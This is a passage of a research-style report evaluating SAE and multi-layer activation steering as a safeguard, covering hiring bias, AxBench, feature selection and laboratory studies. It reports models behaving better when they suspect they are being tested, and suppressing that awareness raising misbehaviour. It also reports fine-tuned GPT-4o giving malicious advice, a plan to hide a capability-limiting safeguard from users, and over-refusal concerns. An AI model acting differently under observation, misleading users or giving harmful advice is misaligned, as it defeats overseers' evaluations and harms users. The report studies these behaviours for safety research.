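If the two groups average 8 and 2 along $u$, the midpoint is 5. An applicant at 7 moves down by 2 and one at 3 moves up by 2, so both end at 5 and the model can no longer use this direction to distinguish them.

Unlike CorrSteer's fixed additions, this edit changes nothing at a layer where the vector is already at the midpoint. Editing every layer therefore doesn't necessarily produce a large total change.

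The remaining differences in interview rates were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Other researchers had earlier tried to erase race from a model's internal vectors, but their edit generalised poorly to new prompt templates. Karvonen and Marks took their directions from short synthetic examples and tested them on real CVs, which makes their result more convincing. Their edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network.

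A model that rejected every applicant would also show no difference between groups. The researchers therefore checked settings where the models had shown no bias to begin with, and found that average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 percentage points. The cost to general knowledge depended on the model:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
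| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Setting the component along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups, rather than to zero, was essential for Gemma 3. When the researchers used zero in early trials, the Gemma 3 models often stopped giving valid answers, though Gemma 2 and Mistral did not. If both groups normally lie well to one side of zero, removing a concept completely can take a model further from its usual state than making the groups equal.

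Karvonen and Marks considered only Black and white applicants and only men and women, and most of their prompts had no detailed job description. They also did not report how well the same edit would work at a single layer. Race and gender are convenient targets because a researcher can make matched pairs of CVs by changing only the name. For a bias without such pairs, it would be harder to find the direction and check that an edit had worked.

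## Comparison with prompts and plain steering vectors

Karvonen and Marks reduced bias in hiring decisions with plain steering vectors, without using an SAE. A developer can also fine-tune a model or write a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the user's messages. SAE features are worth the extra work only if they control a model better than these simpler methods.

### AxBench

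In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on the task of making a model work a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. They took the concepts from SAE feature labels. They tested the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B, steering at one layer at a time. For the prompting method, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), fluency ($f$) and how well it followed the user's instruction ($i$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

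$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/f+1/i},$$

or zero if any of the ratings is zero.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) later used the same ratings and gives some examples. When the model was steered with an alcohol feature and asked for "good evening" in French, it answered "Bonsoir" and added advice to drink responsibly. That answer scored 1.5, with full marks for everything except fluency. When the model was steered towards China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it described Beijing. This answer clearly expressed the concept, but it ignored the question and scored zero.

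Since the lowest score above zero is 1 and the highest is 2, an average score limits how many answers can have avoided a zero:

| Method | Average score | Answers without a zero rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 45–89% |
| Plain steering vector | 0.239 | 12–24% |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 8–17% |

At least five in six answers steered with an SAE feature therefore failed completely on one of the three ratings. Plain steering vectors did only slightly better, so most of the gap between SAE steering and prompting is not specific to SAEs.

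Prompts have an advantage in this test because instruction-tuned models have learned to obey requests like these. Developers have the same advantage when they write a system prompt, so the comparison is still useful to them. A more serious limit is that AxBench measures how well a method adds a concept, whereas most safety uses would suppress one. Users can also try to persuade a model to ignore its system prompt. They can't persuade it to ignore an edit to its internal vectors in the same way, although O'Brien and colleagues found that rewritten requests often got past a steered model too.

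Prompts have done worse than SAE steering on some tasks more closely related to safety. Goyal and colleagues reduced toxicity more with one SAE feature than with a prompt, and Ahsan and Wallace also found that SAE steering worked better than a prompt when models generated fictional patients.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on another practical task, detecting harmful intent in user prompts that differ from the training examples. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal vector directly and needed little compute. The team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment", though two of its members, McDougall and Conmy, later released *Gemma Scope 2*.

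*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports much the same result on related tasks. Simple methods without SAEs did about as well as SAEs at spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, two uses for which SAEs had at first looked promising.

A direction can be poor for detecting a concept and still good for steering, so neither result is direct evidence against SAE steering. The results matter more for conditional steering methods such as REINS, whose gate turns steering on or off based on SAE features. A linear probe might work better for that gate.

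### Features that change the output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that AxBench included too many features that detect a concept without making the model write about it.

To separate the two roles, they multiply a feature's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to score tokens. This gives the 20 tokens the feature promotes most directly. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20.

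For the output score, they greatly amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They then find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If its rank is $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and its probability is $p$, they calculate

$$P=\Bigl(1-\frac{r}{V}\Bigr)p,\qquad S_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is almost 1 for any highly ranked token. The score is therefore close to the increase in probability.

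A layer 8 feature that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A layer 22 feature for hair has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Few features score high on both. In Gemma 2, high input scores are mostly found in the first half of the model and high output scores in the last third. Features in between tend to score low on both.

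The table gives AxBench scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The first six rows are the original results.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (a small trained edit) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering direction) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (a light form of fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Plain steering vector | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.191 | 0.140 |
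| SAE feature, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE feature with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain, which is correct relative to the original SAE results. But scores were higher in their rerun even before they filtered any features, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the judge's ratings vary. Compared with that rerun, choosing features by output score improved the result by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

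When the filter drops a feature, it also drops that feature's concept from the test. The last row therefore covers only concepts for which the SAE has an effective feature, while the prompt's score covers every concept. A fairer comparison would score the other methods on the same reduced set of concepts. The dropped concepts are a limitation for developers, who can name any concept in a prompt, including one missing from the SAE's dictionary.

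### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen tried to improve the labels instead. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, which users had tagged with subjects such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted a tag if this share exceeded a threshold. They then scored how well the predictions matched the users' tags:

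$$F=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+w\,FP+FN},\qquad w=\frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}.$$

$TP$ counts posts where the feature correctly predicts the tag, $FP$ counts false alarms and $FN$ counts misses. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and the researchers set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. The weight $w$ makes scores for rare and common tags comparable, and the low $\pi_0$ makes false alarms reduce the score more. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have a tag, and a feature predicts it for 60 of them and for 20 other posts. The score would be 0.67 with $w=1$, but $w$ is about 10 here, which lowers the score to 0.33.

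The researchers discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. For each pair, they chose one of 20 steering strengths using some instructions and tested it on others.

On the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. The method worked at layer 17 as well as at layer 32, although the researchers had tuned it only at layer 32. Steered answers included the concept almost as often as prompted ones, but prompting had the higher overall score. The researchers did not manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct well.

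The paper's full title includes the claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but the LoRA and plain-vector scores come from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to understand than many automatic descriptions, and LoRA and plain vectors might have improved with them too. As with the output-score filter, the results cover only the concepts that the SAE represents best.

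The two replies give different explanations for why AxBench's features failed. Arad and colleagues conclude that activations do little to predict which features steer well. Jørgensen and Hansen found that their selection worked nearly as well without the output score, so features that closely track a human tag often influence the output. Both groups agree that automatic labels, the starting point for flow graphs, are a poor guide for choosing features to steer with.

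Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

### Features chosen from examples

Other researchers skip the labels and choose features by comparing examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. This requires the same kind of data as a plain steering vector, so the SAE mainly filters out irrelevant differences between the two sets of examples.

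*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compares four such methods with a plain steering vector. One of the four uses SpARE's selection rule. The experiments steered only at layer 14. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model and goal | No steering | Plain vector | Four SAE methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, follow the passage | 41.1 | 60.3 | 58.5–59.8 |
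| Gemma 2 2B, positive reviews | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.4–50.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, non-toxic text | 62.5 | 70.8 | 71.3–73.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, follow the passage | 38.1 | 63.6 | 68.5–70.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, positive reviews | 38.2 | 45.0 | 45.1–65.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, non-toxic text | 62.8 | 67.9 | 72.3–80.8 |

All four SAE methods beat the plain vector in five of the six cases, which is much better than expected from AxBench. Liu and colleagues tuned the number of features for each SAE method but don't describe a similar search for the plain vector's strength, so part of the lead may come from tuning. They also found that one SAE method scored unusually well on toxicity in Llama 2 when it used many features, because the model had started producing meaningless text. They used only 100 features for that method in the main comparison.

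The paper's own method is for features that an SAE has split into several narrower ones. It takes the features that best separate the two sets of examples and adds others with similar decoder directions, giving less weight to less similar ones. This usually raised success by one or two percentage points, and by at most 4.5 on these two models. Simply selecting ten times as many features lowered success. Some of the paper's tables give results for the same setting that differ by several points, so the small gains are weak evidence. The harm from extra features is still a reason for caution in multi-layer steering, which can easily involve hundreds of them.

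*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) compared SAE steering with a prompt. The model had to ask a question about a topic, and steering had to make it a particular kind of question, such as one about causes or alternatives. The method compares how often each feature is active in ordinary questions and in the desired kind. It then chooses the features and their steering strengths together, to bring the first set of frequencies closer to the second.

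In Gemma 2 9B, steering beat the prompt on five of the seven kinds of question. The largest gain was for questions about scope, where the prompt succeeded 25.5% of the time and steering 92.5%. But Morise reports the best of 34 combinations of settings at each of two layers, chosen by their results on the same 200 test topics. Morise did no comparable search for the prompt, and its low success rate on scope questions suggests that better wording might have helped.

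In a small safety test on jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safeguards, the same approach raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's harmlessness rating from 4.47 to 4.86 out of 5. Morise did not compare the approach with a prompt in this test, and none of the eleven safety ratings would reveal over-refusal. Only four of the ten most influential features had an obvious link to danger or refusal. The others responded to phrases such as "Thank you for sharing", so a developer who chose features by their labels would probably have missed them.

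The best steering strength also depends on how many tokens are steered. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered a random share of tokens at one layer and found that the best strength was higher when they steered fewer tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens achieved more than 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering every token. In Gemma 2 2B, repetition and perplexity rose with the share of tokens steered.

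The method beat a prompt in five of six combinations of model and task, covering toxicity, fear and sadness. The models appear to be base versions, which follow instructions less reliably than the models in AxBench, so a prompt would probably work better on a chat model.

### Individual neurons

Two publications from late 2026 raise the possibility of steering with a model's own neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic report that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

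Each neuron in an MLP adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, and that vector can be used for steering just like an SAE decoder direction. Neurons are already part of the model, so they need no extra training, have no reconstruction error and don't vary with an SAE's random initialization. They are also available at every layer, which would remove one of the main obstacles to multi-layer steering in a new model.

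Steering without SAEs could save a lot of money. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), an annotated song about interpretability by one of AxBench's authors, estimates that training the Gemma Scope SAEs would cost $210,000 to $350,000 in computing time. The author also argues that the gated MLPs in most current models already resemble SAEs, which reduces the need for separate ones, but adds that this may be a personal opinion.

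SAEs may miss much of what a model represents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

One direct comparison favours SAE features. Marks and colleagues removed much more gender information from their classifier by using 55 SAE features than by using 55 neurons. Their model, Pythia-70M, is tiny and has no gated MLPs, so the result may not hold for Gemma or Llama.

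Like an SAE feature, a neuron can be easy to interpret without being good for steering. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron has the same gap that Arad and colleagues found in SAE features, between the inputs that activate it and its effect on the output. To replace SAE features, neurons would have to match them in a steering test such as AxBench.

### Comparisons across several layers

All the steering comparisons in AxBench and the later papers on choosing features, labels and strengths involved editing one layer at a time. The evidence for steering several layers comes mainly from the papers that introduced multi-layer methods. In those papers, SpARE beat worked examples in the prompt, though sometimes only slightly. CircuitSteer had mixed results against prompts and plain vectors, and the amounts of steering compared were unequal.

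Two single-layer results weaken the argument that an edit must be repeated at later layers because those layers undo it. Morise added a steering vector at layer 16 of Llama for a single token and measured the active features at layers 20, 24, 28 and 31. A moderate strength brought the features closer to the target pattern at all four layers, and the best strength was similar at each, so later layers had evidently not undone the edit. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) likewise found in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* that a change to the residual stream at layer 17 remained large in the layers above.

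Morise also found that little of the change carried over to the next token. Repeating an edit over many tokens may therefore matter more than repeating it over many layers, although Eshraghi and colleagues' results suggest that not every token needs to be edited.

If most output features are in the last third of the model, a flow graph traced back to the early layers will mainly add features that do little to steer the text. Output scores may understate the value of early features, since the list of promoted tokens is less reliable in early layers. But CorrSteer-A also applies most of its steering strength in Gemma's last layers, so its gain in refusals could come from a few strong late features.

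Steering at several layers might still help with concepts that no single feature captures. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the best SAE score on AxBench is about half the score for prompting, so a multi-layer edit would have to nearly double the SAE score to match prompting. Plain steering vectors might improve just as much if they were applied at the same layers.

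## What developers would need to see before relying on it

A developer who uses multi-layer steering as a safeguard has to decide when to apply it, whereas a researcher can steer a model for one experiment and then switch the steering off. The developer also needs to know how steering works with real users and alongside other safeguards.

### Ways to use it

The simplest option is a fixed edit that runs on every request, although its side effects then reach every user. It adds almost no computation at run time. CircuitSteer adds one ready-made vector at each edited layer. For four layers of Gemma 2 2B, that means about 9,200 additions per token, compared with more than 2 billion multiplications in the model itself. A developer who adds the same vector at every token can store it in the weights as a constant.

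A conditional edit, as in REINS, runs only when a detector flags a request, so the unedited model handles most harmless requests. The detector also requires computation. Calculating all 16,000 features at each of Gemma's 26 layers would take about 1 billion multiplications per token, roughly 40% of what the model itself needs, while calculating 20 selected features takes only about 46,000. Calculating only selected features works for JumpReLU SAEs but not for TopK SAEs, which have to compare all the activations.

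A developer with a good detector may not need steering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes classifiers that detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request to Fable 5 goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. This fallback can reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's runs triggered it, and Fable 5's average score was 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. To improve on such a fallback, a conditional steering edit would have to prevent more harm or disturb fewer harmless tasks.

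Anthropic planned to use steering in a safeguard meant to make Fable 5 less useful for building competing frontier models. Willison (2026) quotes the original card, which lists "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" as possible methods and states that the safeguard would not be visible to users. The quoted passage does not mention SAE features or the number of layers. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Mythos 5, though Anthropic does not attribute the failures to a particular method.

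Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with the visible fallback within two days of the card's release. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* attributes the reversal to public anger and argues that the original plan conflicted with Anthropic's principle that Claude should be open about when it isn't helping fully. Steering is easy to hide because the answer still comes from the same model. A developer who uses steering would therefore have to decide what to tell users when it changes an answer.

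Before releasing a model, researchers can also use steering to find the causes of bad behaviour. They suppress or strengthen a feature in a test copy and see whether the behaviour changes. If it does, they can look for the cause in the training data or retrain the model. Users never receive the steered copy, so side effects matter less, although they can still mislead the researchers.

All three uses require access to a model's internal vectors, which a company that rents a model through an ordinary programming interface does not have. Outsiders can do the work on open models. *selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in gemma 3*, for example, describes steering the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with Google's public SAEs. But anyone who downloads an open model can also remove a steering edit from it. After any further training, the developer must check that the SAEs and the chosen strengths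 still work.

Developers should test steering with their other safeguards in place, such as safety training and output filters, because steering adds protection only if it prevents failures that those miss. Suppose a model would give 100 harmful answers and a filter blocks 90 of them. If steering prevents half of all harmful answers independently of the filter, 5 get through instead of 10. If it prevents only answers that the filter would have blocked anyway, 10 still get through.

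### What OpenAI found in GPT-4o

OpenAI has used SAE features to investigate a side effect of fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-4o to give wrong advice in one field, such as car maintenance. The resulting models also gave malicious or illegal advice on unrelated subjects, and one suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

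The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They measured which features had become more active after the fine-tuning and steered with each of the top 1,000 separately. For the most promising features, they adjusted the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. This left ten features that made the original GPT-4o misbehave when added and reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models when subtracted. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. The researchers did all the steering at one layer.

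Developers could also use such a feature without steering, as an early warning to inspect the fine-tuning data. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the test for misbehaviour. Misbehaviour appeared only once the share of bad examples reached between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject.

Wang and colleagues repaired a model that had learned to write insecure code by training it further on secure code. After 35 training steps, it gave almost no misaligned answers. A permanent steering edit has little to offer when retraining is this easy. The researchers caution that this was a fairly simple case, because they already knew about the behaviour, could reproduce it easily, and were comparing models before and after a brief period of fine-tuning.

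### What Anthropic found before release

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes using steering to check whether the company's safety tests could be trusted. The model often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and it rarely misbehaved when it did, so its good results might not carry over to real use. The researchers used an SAE for the middle layer and found that several features for fake or fictional content had become more active during training. They suppressed ten SAE features one at a time, along with four plain steering vectors.

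On 100 prompts that tempted the model to do something unethical, the unsteered model never misbehaved, and it mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time. Suppressing any of the chosen directions made these remarks less common. Suppressing some of them also raised misbehaviour to as much as 8–9%, still below the roughly 11% of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. Steering with ten random features at the same strength reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehaviour. The effect depended on the test, since no edit caused misbehaviour on a set of prompts about financial crime.

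The edits in this experiment made the model behave worse, which is the opposite of what a safeguard should do. The experiment supports using steering to test explanations before release, but it does not show that steering can make a deployed model safer.

Anthropic has repeated the method on later models. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes that model's card, which reports that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse. This may mean that the model would be less safe in real use than in tests. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the edit removes a protection that would also work in real use.

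For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic changed every layer in the same pass, but used plain steering vectors. At a strength of 1% of the typical vector length in the middle layer, this caused almost no loss of text quality. But in a model with 100 layers, edits this small could add up to the length of a typical vector.

The researchers also steered with five unrelated contrasts, such as the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". The most effective of the three test-awareness vectors clearly increased misbehaviour, but some of the unrelated vectors had effects of comparable size. The unrelated vectors did not consistently change how often the model mentioned being tested, so the evidence that test-awareness steering specifically reduced those remarks is stronger than the evidence that it specifically increased misbehaviour.

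Anthropic could not use its SAEs to measure a related behaviour, whether the model took account of how its work would be graded in training. It suspects that the SAEs lacked the right features or that its way of interpreting features was inadequate. The researchers instead used plain vectors and a system that describes internal vectors in words. Developers who plan to steer against a complex behaviour may therefore find no feature for it at any layer.

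### Models can recover while they write

Later layers can undo part of an edit within a single pass, and a model can also recover while writing an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects and added an unrelated SAE feature at every generated token. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes wandered off the subject, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question, even though the steering was still on.

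The 70-billion-parameter model recovered in this way in 3.8% of answers, compared with less than 1% for four smaller models. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained such a restart. Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths, because stronger steering produced repetitive text. When the prompt included an instruction to stop and return to the subject after straying, the larger model's rate rose to 14.8%. Developers who use a system prompt to keep a model on task could therefore weaken their own steering edits.

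To find out what causes the restarts, the researchers gave the unsteered model the start of an off-topic answer. It restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model, so off-topic text alone can trigger a restart. In a second test, the steered model scored 54.5 for staying on the subject after its own correction, 30.4 after an equally long on-topic passage and 8.7 with neither. On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement, and the cause of the rest is unclear.

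Saadatinia and colleagues argue that compatible edits at successive layers stop the residual stream from returning to its unsteered course. That could help prevent recovery within a forward pass, but the text the model has already written would remain, and that text alone can trigger a restart. McKenzie and colleagues steered only one layer, so it is still unknown whether multi-layer steering makes recovery less common.

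The experiments also covered only harmless subjects and counted only explicit restarts. In a safety setting, the equivalent would be a model that begins to refuse and then complies, which a test that checks only the opening words of an answer would miss. Recovery could also protect a model against someone who steers it towards harm, since the mechanism doesn't distinguish good edits from bad ones.

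### Tests for a safety claim

A developer would need evidence of two kinds: that the edit controls the intended behaviour, and that this control survives ordinary and hostile use.

| Test | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Smooth response to strength | Harmful answers, refusals of harmless requests and unusable answers at several strengths, including some above the planned one |
| Equal total dose | Harmful answers with the multi-layer edit and with the best single layer, at the same total dose and the same text quality |
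| Random features | The effect of the chosen features, compared with many random sets at the same layers and of the same size |
| Strength fixed in advance | Results on new prompts, with error ranges, after the features, layers and strength are final |
| Harmless requests and general ability | Changes in refusals on ordinary traffic and in the quality of long answers |
| Unfamiliar and adversarial prompts | Harmful answers to new kinds of request, and to attacks designed against the steered model |
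| Long conversations and agent tasks | Whole tasks completed, and harmful actions per task |
| Current model size | All of the above on the model that users will get |

The effect of steering should change smoothly with its strength, because the same strength affects different prompts differently. If a slightly stronger edit makes refusals collapse, as in CorrSteer, the planned strength has little safety margin. Results can also differ between closely related goals. When Morise steered a model towards seven kinds of question, stronger steering at first improved results for five of them with little loss of fluency, but this was less clear for the other two. A developer who wants to prevent several kinds of harm would need to measure how the effect changes with strength for each one.

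A comparison with random features shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a random control as mandatory for this kind of experiment and requires it to have the same number of independent directions as the chosen set. The random features should also be about as active as the chosen ones, as they were when McKenzie and colleagues removed features linked to recovery. Using more random sets makes a chance result less likely. A chosen set that was no better than random would beat all of ten random sets one time in eleven, but all of 99 sets only one time in a hundred.

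Fixing the strength in advance prevents a developer from picking a lucky result, but testing on one new set of prompts may not be enough. Cho and colleagues also tested other methods on HarmBench over five random splits of the data. Plain steering vectors gave an average refusal rate of 43.1%, slightly below the unsteered model's, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. Choosing features by SpARE's rule gave an average of 65.4%, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Either method could have looked much better on a single favourable split than it did on average.

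Developers would need large tests to detect rare harms. If a model gives no harmful answers to 100 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 prompts with no failures. Even that result would apply only to prompts of the same kind, and attackers look for different ones. Anthropic had its own staff and outside testers search for ways around the classifiers that protect Fable 5. A steering safeguard would need the same kind of testing, by testers who know it is there.

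Steering with features that seem unrelated to safety can weaken a model's safety behaviour, so a developer should repeat the safety tests after any steering change, even one meant only to alter style.

Agent tasks are especially demanding because errors accumulate. If an edit spoils one step in 200, a task with 100 steps has a 39% chance of at least one spoiled step. Anthropic had to use a lower steering strength on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in multi-turn conversations because the strength used for single prompts degraded the model. A strength chosen on short answers may therefore be too high for an agent.

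Tests on small models may overstate how well steering works in larger ones. Recovery from steering was most common in the largest model that McKenzie and colleagues tested, although they could not separate the effect of size from that of training. They also cite earlier work in which plain steering vectors were less effective in larger models.

### Which cases meet which tests

The table covers flow graphs (the source of the safety prediction), two multi-layer methods tested on harmful output, and the laboratories' own studies. "Current model size" means a size that was current when each study was done.

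| Test | Flow graphs | CorrSteer | CircuitSteer | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Layers changed* | Several | Several | Several | One | One | All |
| *SAE features used* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smooth response to strength | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Equal total dose | No | No | No | – | – | No |
| Random features | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
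| Strength fixed in advance | No | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Harmless requests and general ability | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Unfamiliar and adversarial prompts | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Long conversations and agent tasks | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Current model size | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some entries are marked "partly" because the tests were incomplete. For example, CorrSteer's random control did not cover refusals, and OpenAI compared its features with other candidates instead of a random set. Others are marked this way because the results were mixed, as with CorrSteer's over-refusal and the random controls for CircuitSteer and Mythos 5.

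The laboratories were not trying to show that steering was ready for users, so a "no" in their columns does not mean their studies failed. But the studies with long conversations and leading models used either one layer or plain vectors, while methods that combine SAE features from several layers have mostly been tested on small models and short texts.

Outside researchers could run the missing tests at equal total dose fairly easily, because the models and SAEs behind all three multi-layer SAE methods are public. Testing such a method on a leading commercial model in long agent tasks would be much harder. Only the company that owns the model could do it, and it would first need SAEs for several layers. OpenAI and Anthropic each describe training an SAE for the middle layer in their studies of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.
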